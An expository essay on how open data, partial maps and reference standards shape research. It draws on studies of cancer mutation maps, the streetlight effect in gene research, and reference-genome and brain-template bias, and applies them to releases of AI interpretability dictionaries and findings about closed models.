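The studies of genes, mice and cells examined the effect of easier access to things that already existed. Kao (2023), in *Charted Territory*, examined the effect of publishing new maps of the mutations in tumours. From 2004 to 2016, 168 large projects searched tumours for mutations, usually across all genes, and made the results public. Kao tested whether drug companies then started more clinical trials for patients with those mutations.

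Kao's study compares 30,223 gene-cancer pairs, each matching one gene with one type of cancer, such as BRCA2 and ovarian cancer. The mapping projects reported mutations in 58 percent of them. Kao compares genes within the same cancer, before and after a project reports a mutation, because the projects may have favoured cancers with larger markets. Most projects sequenced every gene, so they had little opportunity to favour promising ones.

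After a project disclosed a mutation, private investment in phase II trials, the first major tests of whether a drug works, rose by 66 percent. Combined public and private investment rose by 46 percent. The increase was larger for mutations that probably drive a cancer's growth than for those that are probably harmless, as expected if companies were responding to the information in the maps.

Firms that had already tested a drug for a related disease were among those that gained most. They could move quickly because regulators let them skip some of the early safety research. For example, the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large NIH mapping programme, reported in 2011 that BRCA mutations were linked to ovarian cancer as well as breast cancer. Companies testing drugs called PARP inhibitors for breast cancer could then try them on ovarian cancer.

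The maps also had a larger effect on firms with little mapping data of their own, which Kao identified mainly by how many papers on gene sequencing they had published before 2004. These are not necessarily the established firms, as the two measures are only weakly correlated. A public map can therefore help both established companies and poorly informed ones.

Companies also seem to have made better decisions. When a map was available, trials were more likely to have promising results, and companies were more likely to continue with good drugs and drop poor ones. Kao roughly estimates that $2 billion of mapping leads to four additional cancer drugs with a market value of $4 billion.

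The 66 percent figure warrants some caution. Kao links a trial to a gene when the trial uses that gene to select patients. If a company would have tested the same drug anyway but now restricts the trial to patients with a newly reported mutation, that trial counts as an increase. Firms were also learning about mutations from their own smaller projects, and trials involving particular genes were becoming more common before most of the maps appeared. More trials on mapped mutations could also mean less attention to others, a form of the streetlight effect.

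### Published findings about closed models

An AI company can publish a finding about a closed model, whose trained parameters it keeps private, or release the files that outsiders need to test a finding. Anthropic did the first in 2024 with its map of Claude 3.0 Sonnet. Outsiders could read about the features, but without the model's parameters they could not run new text through it to check whether a feature responded as its label implied. They can run this check with Gemma Scope, because its dictionaries and the Gemma 2 models are free to download.

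Kao's study is the closest match for findings about closed models. Drug companies acted on the published maps without getting the sequenced tumours, because they could look for a mutation in the same gene in their own patients. An outsider who reads about a feature in Claude can't look up the same location in another model, and can at most search an open-weight model for something similar. Neither finding a similar feature nor failing to find one would show whether the original finding was right.

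Kao's results give some reason to expect that published findings will influence what other researchers work on, particularly those who already have methods they can apply quickly. They give no reason to think publication makes a finding checkable. The difference between driver and passenger mutations may also apply to model features. A list of features is probably more useful if the company also reports which ones change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them.

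Academics had more access to Celera's sequence than outsiders have to a closed model, because they could get the sequence itself on a DVD and test ideas against it. So although Celera was also a company with a closed resource, Williams's estimate of 20 to 30 percent doesn't measure what science loses when a model stays closed. The loss could easily be larger, because most of the relevant experiments on a closed model are impossible, not just discouraged. The study also can't show whether a company would have built its model at all if it had been required to release it.

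### Released dictionaries and models

Williams's study and the mouse study are most relevant when a company releases a dictionary or a model but attaches conditions. Both suggest that conditions deter people even if they formally permit academic research, and that vagueness is part of the reason. A researcher who can't tell whether the licence allows sharing a corrected set of labels may choose another model. Easier terms would probably most help laboratories without much computing power and people from other fields, since established interpretability groups can often train their own dictionaries. The mouse results and Kao's finding about firms with little mapping data both suggest this.

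The gain should be larger when a substitute is harder to make. A laboratory without DuPont's permission faced at least 18 months of work and a possible lawsuit. A competent group can train its own dictionary for a small open-weight model, so a free one saves it less. A free dictionary for a very large model saves more, but the group also needs enough computing power to run the model.

Furman and Stern's study suggests that there may be much to gain from a body that stores dictionaries, checks them and helps people use them, even when they are already free to download. The checks would have to differ from those for cell cultures, which can become contaminated. A computer can easily confirm that two copies of a dictionary are identical, so errors are more likely to arise because someone has mislabelled a feature or paired the dictionary with the wrong version of a model. Confirming that a label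 is correct takes experiments and is harder than identifying a cell line.

Timing is another reason to expect smaller effects in AI. The benefits of open access to mice and cell cultures kept growing for years, and the largest estimates for cells come a decade after the transfer, but few leading AI models stay in use that long.

An increase in citations and clinical trials also doesn't show that research improved. These counts reflect what people worked on, and scientists who unknowingly studied HeLa cells cited one another's papers too. If a widely used dictionary misrepresents its model, free access could spread the error faster.

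A natural experiment in interpretability would need a change in access that had little to do with scientific interest. For instance, a company might publish findings about several models and later have to release some of them because of a court ruling or a merger. Researchers could then compare follow-up work on the released and unreleased models, before and after the change. Ordinary releases are much less informative, because companies may well choose to release the models that people already want to study.

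## Model, game and field data: how partial maps narrow a search

Open materials tend to attract more research, but that research doesn't necessarily go where the best discoveries are. If geneticists have good data on one fairly promising gene and hardly any on thousands of others, they may stay with the promising one. This is called the streetlight effect, after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024, revised 2025), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues studied the effect with a mathematical model, an online game and records of genetic research. Their main claim is that accurate information can leave a group worse off even if everyone in it acts sensibly.

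### A known project that is good enough

In the model, several agents (people or teams) each choose one project per period, for two periods. Each project has a low, medium or high value. The agents know how likely each value is, but not which project has which. They choose in turn, in random order, and can see what others have picked. After the first period, everyone learns the value of every project that somebody tried. In the second period, each agent can pick one of those projects or a new one. An agent earns the value of both picks, and agents who pick the same project all get its full value.

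Suppose there are five agents and five projects. Low, medium and high projects are worth 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so an unknown project is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5 on average. All the projects look alike at first, so the agents do best if each tries a different one in the first period, which gives everyone more to choose from later. The chance that at least one of the five is high is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, and the chance that the best one is medium is 0.8⁵ − 0.5⁵ = 0.30. In the second period everyone picks the best project, which is worth 0.67 × 10 + 0.30 × 5 = 8.2 on average. Each agent expects 3.5 + 8.2 = 11.7 in total.

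Suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is medium. An agent who picks it twice gets 10. An agent who tries an unknown project first gives up 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 on average in the first period. There is a 0.2 chance that the unknown project is high, which would add 5 in the second period, so the average gain is 1. Since the average loss is larger than the average gain, nobody explores. Each agent gets 10, and the group never finds a high project.

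This calculation leaves out the other four agents, who could also switch to a high project if someone found one. Each would gain 1 on average. One agent's attempt would therefore reduce its own payoff by 0.5 and raise the others' combined payoff by 4, but each agent prefers to let someone else make the attempt, which economists call free riding.

| What the agents know at the start | Expected total per agent | Chance that the group finds a high project |
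|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7 | 67% |
| One project is low | 11.1 | 59% |
| One project is medium | 10 | 0% |
| One project is high | 20 | 100% |

The comparison between the first and third rows is slightly unfair, because a group with a medium project has only four chances of a high one. But if one of the five projects were medium and nobody knew which, each agent would still expect about 11.8, and the group would find a high project 59 percent of the time. The loss therefore comes from knowing which project is medium.

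The trap exists only when a medium project is worth between about 4.4 and 6.2, given these probabilities and values of 0 and 10 for low and high projects. An individual does better by exploring if the medium project is worth less than that, and the whole group does better by settling for it if it is worth more. Hoelzemann and colleagues conclude that high projects must be rare enough to discourage an individual from exploring but common enough for the group to benefit from exploration.

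Competition also weakens the trap. In a second version of the model, only a limited number of agents can profit from the same project, and latecomers get nothing. If the limit in the example is three, three agents take the medium project and the other two have to explore, so the group has a 36 percent chance of finding a high project in the first period. If the limit is one, the agents try all four unknown projects and the chance rises to 59 percent.

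### What players did in the game

Hoelzemann and colleagues registered their plans in advance and ran the game in December 2024 with 180 people recruited through an economics laboratory in Vienna. Players in groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60 percent chance of hiding a topaz, 20 percent a ruby and 20 percent a diamond. In one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11, in that order. The rules otherwise followed the model. In some rounds players could see one mountain's gem from the start, and a random script chose which one.

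Without this information, groups found a diamond in every round that had one. When they could see a ruby from the start, they found a diamond in only 46 percent of the rounds that had one. After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate the fall at 56 percentage points. They write this as "56%", which is equivalent because the starting rate was 100 percent. Group earnings fell by only about 5 percent. Seeing the ruby raised earnings in the first period but lowered them by more in the second, so a group that looked only at its early results would have thought the information was helping.

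Players explored more than the model predicts. For every set of gem values in the game, a player who cares only about personal earnings should take the ruby and not explore the other mountains. But groups that could see a ruby still tried 45 percent of the hidden mountains, compared with 83 percent in groups with no information. Players who were more cautious in a separate gambling task were more likely to take the ruby. Practice over the 20 rounds made no clear difference.

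Competition weakened the effect, as the model predicts. When only three players could profit from a mountain, seeing a ruby reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points and no longer reduced earnings. When only one player could profit, seeing a ruby had no effect on the chance of finding a diamond. These two versions had 30 players each, and the 24-point estimate is only weakly significant.

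Because a script determined what was revealed, the game is strong evidence that a mediocre find can stop people from searching. It is weaker evidence about science because the players knew the exact odds, couldn't talk to one another and couldn't pay someone to explore, which is much of what research funders do.

### Diseases with a promising early gene

Two rare diseases illustrate how this might happen in genetics. People with Tangier disease have very little HDL cholesterol in their blood. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. It took them until 1999 to identify the actual cause, mutations in ABCA1. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak links to genes. Researchers kept trying other genes and found the cause, APC, in 1991. Scientists had published a similar number of papers on both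 diseases.

To test for a general pattern, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence for links between genes and diseases. They called a link low-value if its score was in the bottom 60 percent, high-value if in the top 10 percent, and medium-value otherwise. (The APOA1 link barely counts as medium-value.) For each disease, they took the best link that researchers had found by 2000. They compared diseases whose best link was medium-value with those whose best link was low-value, adjusting for the type of disease and the number of papers.

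In their introduction, they report that among 3,864 diseases, those with a medium early find were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough later, and that the breakthrough was delayed by 2.8 years on average. Their main results, which cover 4,760 diseases, are smaller, with a difference of 10.5 points and a delay of 1.7 years. The larger figures match a secondary check on diseases with more than 25 papers, so the smaller ones are the better guide.

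The evidence that researchers explored less is fairly strong. Diseases with a medium early find had about 20 percent fewer new genes per paper after 2000. In another analysis, which tracked each disease from year to year, exploration dropped right after the first medium find, with no sign of an earlier decline. It also dropped among diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where scientists had good reason to expect a better find.

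The evidence that they missed breakthroughs is weaker. The difference shrinks to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance, if a breakthrough has to score in the top 5 percent instead of the top 10, or if the early period ends in 1995. A medium early find may also be a sign that a disease has no single powerful gene, in which case there was no breakthrough to miss. When Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the delay was 0.7 years and no longer statistically significant. The 1.7-year delay seems to come from counting diseases without a breakthrough as if one had arrived in 2019, so it partly measures the same thing as the 10.5-point difference.

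### The mouse-gene instrument

Scientists chose which genes to study first, so diseases with medium early finds may have differed from the others from the start. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that influences the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through it. Their instrument relies on the fact that many human genes have a close counterpart in mice, which makes those genes cheaper to study. Genes with a counterpart appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier than others, and scientists were about 27 percent more likely to have studied them before 2000.

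For each disease, Hoelzemann and colleagues took the candidate genes with a mouse counterpart and calculated what share of them were medium-value. Tangier disease had 27 such genes, 7 of them medium-value (26 percent). Gardner syndrome had 23, of which 2 were medium-value (about 9 percent). If scientists start with mouse genes because they are convenient, a high share makes an early medium-value find more likely for reasons unrelated to how difficult the disease is. The share predicted early medium-value finds well.

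But the resulting estimates are too large to be plausible. By these estimates, an early medium find makes a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely, delays it by almost 16 years, and reduces exploration by 0.85 new genes per paper. That reduction is larger than the average for diseases in the data, which was only 0.73 new genes per paper.

One likely reason is that this analysis compares medium finds with low and high finds together, while the main analysis compares them only with low ones. A disease with a high-value find by 2000 already has its breakthrough, so including such diseases makes those with medium finds look much worse.

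The share of medium genes may also affect the outcome directly. When more of a disease's mouse genes are medium, fewer can be high, which leaves fewer breakthroughs to find however researchers search. The scores add to this problem because DisGeNET calculated them in 2020, from all the research up to then. Evidence from mice or rats adds 0.2 to a score between 0 and 1, so a gene's score partly depends on whether somebody studied it in rodents. Hoelzemann and colleagues got similar but weaker results with scores from 2015, but those also came much later than the early finds. The instrument therefore adds little to the simpler comparisons.

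### Genes that few people study

Researchers certainly concentrate on a small share of human genes, whatever the exact effect of early finds. Charuchandra reports in *Scientists Play Favorites with Studying Human Genes. Here’s Why* that biomedical researchers have studied only about 2,000 of roughly 20,000 genes. The article describes a 2018 study by Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, which found that 5 percent of genes account for half of the publications. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 make up 16 percent of the total but accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

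Some genes deserve more attention than others. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were three to five times as likely to have genetic evidence of importance, such as signs that people cannot tolerate the loss of the gene. But the gap in attention between the most and least studied genes was much wider, about 13-fold. The researchers could also predict fairly well how many papers a gene had from 15 properties, including its length and how much of its product a cell makes. Many of these properties made a gene easier to study with older methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in animals made the predictions nearly perfect.

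Little has changed since. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly attention is spread across human proteins, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every protein gets equal attention and 1 if a single protein gets all of it. The coefficient was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The proteins that had the most attention by 2013 also tended to gain the most over the next nine years, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

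Modern experiments could in principle correct this, because many of them measure nearly all genes at once. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson et al., 2024) examines where neglected genes drop out of the research process. Together, 148 studies of gene activity found significant changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161. Abstracts have no room for thousands of names, but the 161 were also much better studied than the rest. This was still true when the researchers picked one gene at random from each abstract. Later papers that cited the studies also mostly favoured well-known genes. Three other types of experiment gave similar results.

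Neglected genes therefore appear in the experimental data but drop out before the write-up. Richardson and colleagues can't tell exactly when or why. Fear of a poor reception doesn't seem justified, since papers on less studied genes have generally received more citations since 2001, although there was no clear difference for large-scale experiments. Of the 45 factors they tested, one of the best predictors of which genes authors named was whether a widely used catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made piece of DNA for experiments) for the gene. They suspect that laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study. If so, the catalogue partly reflects earlier choices, but it also makes it easier for other laboratories to study the same genes.

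A new disease has no literature of its own at first, so it can show whether researchers carry over habits from earlier work. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that early researchers had ignored genes that genome-wide data linked to the disease, unless those genes were already better studied than others before the pandemic. *Selecting genes for analysis using historically contingent progress* found a similar pattern in the worm *C. elegans*. It compared 398 data tables and found genes that appear in many of them but that hardly anyone has studied.

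None of this research isolates the effect of early data, and some genes are neglected for practical reasons. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that less studied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active and confined to fewer tissues. Such genes may have no counterpart in a mouse and no visible effect in a standard cell culture. But difficulty can't fully explain the neglect, because Stoeger and colleagues found that 27 percent of genes had never had a full publication, and that data on possible experiments already existed for 83 percent of those.

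### Companies that followed false leads

The model assumes that the revealed value is correct, but real maps contain errors. *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) shows how drug companies respond to such errors. It tracks the companies' behavior after genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease and list the genes that seem to differ. Academics run most of these studies and publish the results openly. After a study linked a gene to a disease, companies filed 125 percent more patent applications on that gene-disease pair.

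Most of the links were probably wrong. Later studies of the same disease failed to confirm 84 percent of them, though some of those studies may have missed a real link. About 35 percent of the additional patent applications were based on these unconfirmed links. Only the patents based on confirmed links led to more highly cited patents, and those based on unconfirmed links did not lead to new drugs either.

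Tranchero then compared companies that had published research on the gene in question with those that had not. Companies without this knowledge responded more strongly to new links, but their response to false links was over three times as large. In an earlier study of cancer maps, Kao also found larger effects on firms with little mapping data of their own. Tranchero's results suggest that a larger response isn't always a larger benefit. Research on how genes cause disease helped companies avoid false leads, but general experience with the disease or with running clinical trials did not.

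Tranchero's second test deals with wrong labels. An association study finds a place in the genome, and its authors must decide which gene that place belongs to. Early authors sometimes named a neighbouring gene by mistake, and database curators later corrected 9,273 such cases. Only companies with no research on the wrongly named gene increased their investment in it.

### When openness widens research and when it narrows it

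These results seem to conflict with the evidence on open access, such as the new researchers and topics that followed cheaper access to engineered mice. The difference in what became available explains much of the apparent conflict. Laboratories can use an engineered mouse to study questions nobody has tried, so cheaper access to mice makes exploring cheaper. A report that a certain gene is fairly promising doesn't make other genes cheaper to study, and it makes them look worse by comparison.

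In the example with five agents and a known medium project, the first agent to explore loses 0.5 on average. The fourth would lose about 1, because by then someone else may already have found a high project. If a free tool raised the net payoff of each attempt by 1, the agents would try all four unknown projects even with the medium one available. A release that contains both a tool and a finding could therefore widen or narrow research, depending on which has the larger effect.

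The effect also depends on how many projects the information covers. If the agents knew the value of all five projects from the start, each would expect 16.4, compared with 11.7 with no information. Revealing one randomly chosen project raises the average to 12.6 per agent, which is the average of the table's rows weighted by the chances that the project is low, medium or high. But it lowers the chance that the group ends up with a high project from 67 to 50 percent. In this example, partial information raises average output but reduces the number of top discoveries, so the same release could appear beneficial in a study that counts papers and harmful in one that counts breakthroughs.

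Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", maps that cover the whole space, and give the Human Genome Project as an example. The history of gene research makes this look too optimistic. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that, with rare exceptions, the project was not enough to make scientists explore new genes. It showed where every gene is, but knowledge of what the genes do remained as uneven as before, and scientists probably choose projects by what they know about a gene's function.

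They also suggest holding back middling results unless there is strong evidence that a lead is valuable. This may suit a company that can assign its own staff to explore. It is worse advice for a whole field, because nobody knows in advance which results are middling. The restrictions on Celera's genes also show that withholding data has its own drawbacks.

Rewards explain some of the remaining difference. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite evidence that academic projects that come second to a finding get about 79 percent as many citations as those that come first. This resembles the version of the model where everyone gets full value, so academics have good reason to crowd around a known lead. A drug company may gain little from a target that a competitor has already patented, so it has more reason to look elsewhere.

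The field data support this only weakly. Among diseases with few researchers, a medium early find made a breakthrough 17 percentage points less likely. Among diseases with many, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could also be 17 points. Competition also has a downside, since researchers in a race may do hastier work.

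### What to expect from a partial release

Suppose an AI company releases labelled feature dictionaries for two layers of a 40-layer open-weight model. Researchers can start on those two layers at once, but must first train a dictionary to study any other layer. The streetlight model predicts that they will concentrate on the two layers if the results there are good enough to publish, even if a better explanation of the behaviour they care about lies in another layer or a different model. The risk is greatest when the dictionaries work moderately well, because if the two layers yielded nothing, researchers would probably move on and lose little.

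The effect should be strongest for large models, because few groups can afford to train their own dictionary for another layer. A free dictionary also saves the most work on these models, so the most useful releases may be the ones that narrow research the most.

A company can influence this through what it includes in a release. Training code and plain dictionaries for all 40 layers would make exploring cheaper, as the free tool does in the example. Detailed labels for two layers would mainly make those two more attractive. If a company wants to encourage broad research on a limited budget, it should probably spread its labels over many layers instead of perfecting them for two.

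Labels will probably attract newcomers most, and newcomers will be least able to tell which ones are wrong. Among the companies Tranchero studied, those with no research on a gene were in a similar position when a study named the wrong gene. This is another reason for AI companies to report which labels they have tested by altering the feature.

The game and the gene data both give good reason to expect that follow-up research will concentrate on whatever a release covers. It is less certain that the field will miss important discoveries as a result, because the effect on breakthroughs is clear in the game but uncertain in the disease data. Interpretability researchers also don't know the odds of a major finding, or even agree on what would count as one, so they can't make the calculation that the model's agents make. Papers already cluster on a few AI models, but those models may have been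 popular before companies released anything for them.

A company could test the prediction with little extra effort by choosing at random which layers to cover first. If the number of papers on the covered layers rose while the number on the other layers held steady, the release would have added research. If the number on the other layers fell, the release would probably have drawn some research away from them.

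## Measurement studies: errors caused by relying on one reference

A reference can affect which questions researchers ask and can lead them to wrong answers. Wrong answers are easier to measure, because researchers can check results against a known answer.

### How software places a short read

Most laboratories sequence DNA in short pieces, called reads, and cover each part of a genome 10 to 30 times, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Detecting human diversity*. Software then searches the reference for the place most similar to each read.

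Suppose the software gives a 100-letter read one point for each matching letter, subtracts four for each mismatch, and drops any read that scores below 70 everywhere. (Real programs use more elaborate rules.) Four reads from one patient could then have these results:

- A read identical to the reference scores 100, and the software places it.
- A read with one unusual letter scores 99 − 4 = 95. The software places it and reports the letter as a variant.
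- A read with eight unusual letters scores 92 − 32 = 60. The software drops it, and none of the eight appears in the results.
- A read with three unusual letters scores 97 − 12 = 85 in its true place. But the reference also contains a near copy of the same gene, which differs from the read by only one letter and so scores 95. The software puts the read there, misses three real variants and reports a false one.

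Long insertions are harder still. If a patient has 10,000 letters that the reference lacks, reads from the middle of that stretch have no correct position in the reference. The software misses the insertion, so the patient's DNA looks more like the reference than it is.

Losing only some of the reads can also distort a result. Suppose a patient has an A from one parent and a G from the other, and the laboratory has 15 reads of each. The reference has the A, and the G is close to several other letters that differ from the reference, so the software drops 6 of the G reads, leaving 15 and 9. That is usually enough to detect both letters. But if the reads come from RNA, a biologist may conclude that the gene copy with the A is more active, when both are equally active. Ballouz and colleagues say that reference bias has a major impact on this type of RNA study.

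### When the reference has the rare letter

Suppose that at some position 95 percent of all chromosome copies in a population have an A and 5 percent have a G, and that the reference has the G. Each person has two copies. If people inherit them independently, about 9,025 out of 10,000 people have two As (0.95²), 950 have one of each and 25 have two Gs. The software reports a variant on both copies for the 9,025 people with the ordinary sequence, and reports nothing for the 25 with two Gs. If the G raises the risk of a disease, as the reference's letter at the factor V Leiden position did in build 37, the software misses the people a doctor most needs to find.

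The reference genome has the less common letter at about two million positions, and Ballouz and colleagues tested whether this was abnormal. They took 100 people from the 1000 Genomes Project and reduced each person's two sets of chromosomes to a single sequence, picking a letter at random wherever the two differed. These sequences had almost the same mix of common and rare letters as the reference. This is their main reason for calling the reference a type specimen. It is a good example of a human genome, but no better as a baseline than anyone else's.

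They also compared people's DNA with the standard reference. At nearly two-thirds of the positions where a person had two copies of a non-reference letter, that letter was the more common one in the population. Their consensus genome cut the number of two-copy variants by about a million per person. Separate consensus genomes for five broad populations reduced the number modestly further, and using 26 populations added little. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing the original reference's rare letters rather than from matching the reference to a person's ancestry.

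The original reports accurately described differences from the reference, so a consensus would not correct a million errors per person. The analysis covered only single letters with two known versions. A 2016 study by Karthikeyan and colleagues, which Ballouz and colleagues cite, is more direct evidence about accuracy. In that study, using a consensus-style genome eliminated 30 percent of false variants and improved the detection of true ones by 8 percent.

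### Accuracy tests of the pangenome

The pangenome should help with dropped and misplaced reads as well as rare letters. Researchers test this with DNA from a few people whose genomes other laboratories have studied so thoroughly that most of the right answers are known.

Liao and colleagues tested the first version in *A draft human pangenome reference*. For one person whose genome they had left out of the pangenome, a standard program missed or falsely reported 36,144 variants with GRCh38 and 21,700 with the pangenome. That is 40 percent fewer errors, compared with an average reduction of 34 percent. A different program, which used GRCh38 with alternative sequences added at known variants, made 26,852 errors for the same person. This suggests that extending the old reference can achieve much of the gain, although the two programs also differ in other ways. Adding data from the person's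 parents to the pangenome analysis cut the errors to 10,098, so the reference was only one of several sources of error.

The gains were larger for long differences and repetitive DNA. In a set of highly variable repeats, software failed to place simulated reads 6.6 to 8.5 times as often with GRCh38 as with the pangenome. Liao and colleagues also found an average of 18,483 large variants per person, compared with 9,596 in an earlier catalogue based on a single reference. Some of the variants they found will be wrong. In a check on one person's medically important but hard-to-read genes, about a quarter of the large variants the method reported were false.

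When Lucas and colleagues tested the second version in 2026, the pangenome reduced errors by 36 to 52.4 percent, depending on the sequencing technology, and by 50.1 to 67.7 percent for single letters. These figures are higher than the 34 percent from 2023, but the test also used a more complete set of right answers, so the additional genomes may not explain the improvement. *Leveraging human pangenome for improved somatic variant detection* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It tested mutations that only some of a sample's cells share, as in a tumour, and found no evident difference between three successive versions of the graph. The pangenome raised the share of reported single-letter mutations that were real from 96.3 to 97.3 percent, and the share of real ones that the software found from 71.5 to 72.8 percent. The software missed the rest presumably in large part because few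 reads contain a mutation that is rare in the sample.

Such tests probably make ordinary results look better than they are. Li (2025) points out in *Finding easy regions for short-read variant calling from pangenome data* that the usual error rates of under 0.5 percent apply only to regions where researchers are confident of the right answer. The rate could be ten times higher for a new patient, for whom no one has listed such regions.

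### How much DNA the reference lacks

Sherman, Forman and colleagues (2019), in *Assembly of a pan-genome from deep sequencing of 910 humans*, compared 1.19 trillion reads from 910 people of African descent with GRCh38 and kept the reads that did not fit anywhere, which software normally drops. They joined each person's overlapping reads into longer pieces, removed pieces under 1,000 letters and any that seemed to come from microbes, and then merged duplicates. The remaining 125,715 pieces contained 296.5 million letters, equal to about 10 percent of the genome. Steven Salzberg, who led the group, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that he had expected between 8 and 40 million letters.

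This figure is much larger than the amount of DNA that the reference lacks for each person. The average participant had 859 of the pieces, or about 2 million letters if they were of typical length, which is less than 0.1 percent of a genome. About half of the pieces appeared in only one participant and in neither of the two genomes, one Chinese and one Korean, that the researchers checked. But pieces totaling 120.7 million letters matched at least one of those two genomes, so much of the sequence is not specific to people of African descent.

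Deanna Church, who helped build the human reference at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, objected to the 300 million figure itself. Short reads don't show which of a person's two chromosome copies they came from, so software may join parts of the two copies into a sequence that nobody has. That sequence may match the reference poorly and look new, even though it comes from a highly variable region that the reference includes.

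Church also described an experiment from the preparation of GRCh38. The team took new sequences that they knew were absent from GRCh37, cut them into reads, and compared the reads with GRCh37. About 70 percent matched anyway. Church used this to show that a sequence can be missing from a reference and still match it somewhere. Dropped reads are therefore a poor measure of missing DNA, but the experiment does not show that 300 million is too high. A method that collects only dropped reads would miss most of the reads in this experiment, so it could also undercount.

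Later research supports part of Church's caution. *Uncovering Functional Sequence Gaps in Human Reference Genomes* (2025) compared the pieces with newer genomes and found close matches for 83 percent of them among the 47 people in the first pangenome. Most of the pieces resemble real human DNA, so faulty joins are unlikely to explain most of the total. But 40 percent matched T2T-CHM13, the gapless sequence of a single genome, and nearly all of those matches involved centromeres and other repetitive DNA. Many of the missing pieces therefore seem to come from gaps in GRCh38 that affect everyone.

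The total also depends heavily on the method. *Building a Chinese pan-genome of 486 individuals* reports 276 million letters missing from the reference among Han Chinese people, and classes only 46.6 million of them as common. *HUPAN*, which used different software on 275 Han Chinese genomes, found 29.5 million missing letters.

In *Assembling unmapped reads reveals hidden variation in South Asian genomes*, Das, Biddanda and colleagues (2025) studied reads from 640 people that did not map to the reference. They assembled about 2 million letters of DNA per person with GRCh38 as the reference, but only about 550,000 with T2T-CHM13. Using the first pangenome lowered this by only about another 10 percent. In the 21 people who also had long-read data, over 85 percent of the assembled pieces matched it, so most were real. People from African populations had somewhat more missing sequence than South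 Asians, but Europeans had nearly as much as other non-Africans, even though T2T-CHM13 is genetically closest to Europeans. So the largest improvement came from filling gaps in the reference, and much of what is still missing is probably rare DNA that a small pangenome can't be expected to include.

An unsuitable reference can be especially harmful in a medically important region, even when researchers use long reads. *Mapping long-read sequences to a complete reference genome reveals uncaptured variants* (2026) examined the genes behind sickle cell disease in four populations of African ancestry. Mapping the reads to GRCh38 produced many variants that were probably false.

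### Fitting brains to a standard template

Brain researchers face a similar problem when software fits people's scans to a template such as MNI152. The more the software has to change a scan, the more likely it is to put part of the brain in the wrong place.

In *Construction of brain atlases based on a multi-center MRI dataset*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2015) made a brain template from scans of 2,020 Chinese adults. It is 161 millimetres long, compared with 177 for the MNI152 template. They fitted scans of ten other Chinese adults to both templates, and fitting them to MNI152 required more reshaping. They also had software outline the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, in 20 people and compared its outlines with ones drawn by hand. They scored overlap as twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, so a perfect match scores 1. The score was 0.758 with the Chinese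 atlas and 0.699 with AAL, a widely used atlas.

These results don't isolate the effect of population. AAL comes from one man's brain, while the Chinese atlas averages many. The team's hand-drawn outlines may also follow the same conventions as its atlas. An earlier template, made from 56 young Chinese men, is 171 millimetres long. It differs in length from the newer Chinese template by 10 millimetres, and the newer template differs from MNI152 by 16. The age and sex of the people scanned and the method of averaging probably matter too.

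The evidence is stronger for children, whose brains differ more from the adult template. *Age-Specific Average Head Template for Typically Developing 6-Month-Old Infants* cites errors of up to a centimetre when researchers fit young brains to adult templates. *High-resolution pediatric age–specific 18F-FDG PET template* fitted scans of 16 children aged 6 to 10 to an adult template and to one for their age. The scans' similarity to the template was 0.722 for the adult template and 0.846 for the children's. This comparison is slightly circular, because a template made from children looks more like a child's scan. But studies that compare children need the scans to match one another, and the scans also did this better after fitting to the children's template (0.816 compared with 0.699).

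Weng, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Individual Variation for fMRI Studies in Children*, showed that the choice of template can change a study's conclusion. They scanned 29 Chinese children, 16 of whom had a year of training in mental abacus calculation, during a memory task. The trained group had significantly more activity in a region behind the right eye when the researchers used a template for Chinese children or one made from the 29 participants, but the difference was not significant with the adult MNI template. This doesn't prove that the adult template gave the wrong answer, because nobody knows independently whether the difference is real.

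Disease changes the brain too. *Automated Spatial Brain Normalization and Hindbrain White Matter Reference Tissue* measured how this affects scan results in mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease. When researchers fitted scans from the late stage to templates from two earlier stages, they underestimated the signal by 0.6 and 2.9 percent on average. Individual results also shifted towards the template, so a mouse with a signal 10 percent above the template's came out about 1.4 percent too low. These errors are small, but researchers in an early study of a treatment may be looking for small changes.

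### What users can correct without a new reference

Databases such as gnomAD help users deal with many of the rare letters in the reference, because they show when a reported variant is common. It is harder to catch a patient who shares the reference's rare letter, because software reports nothing. A laboratory needs a list of these positions and has to check each one, and geneticists have written programs that do this.

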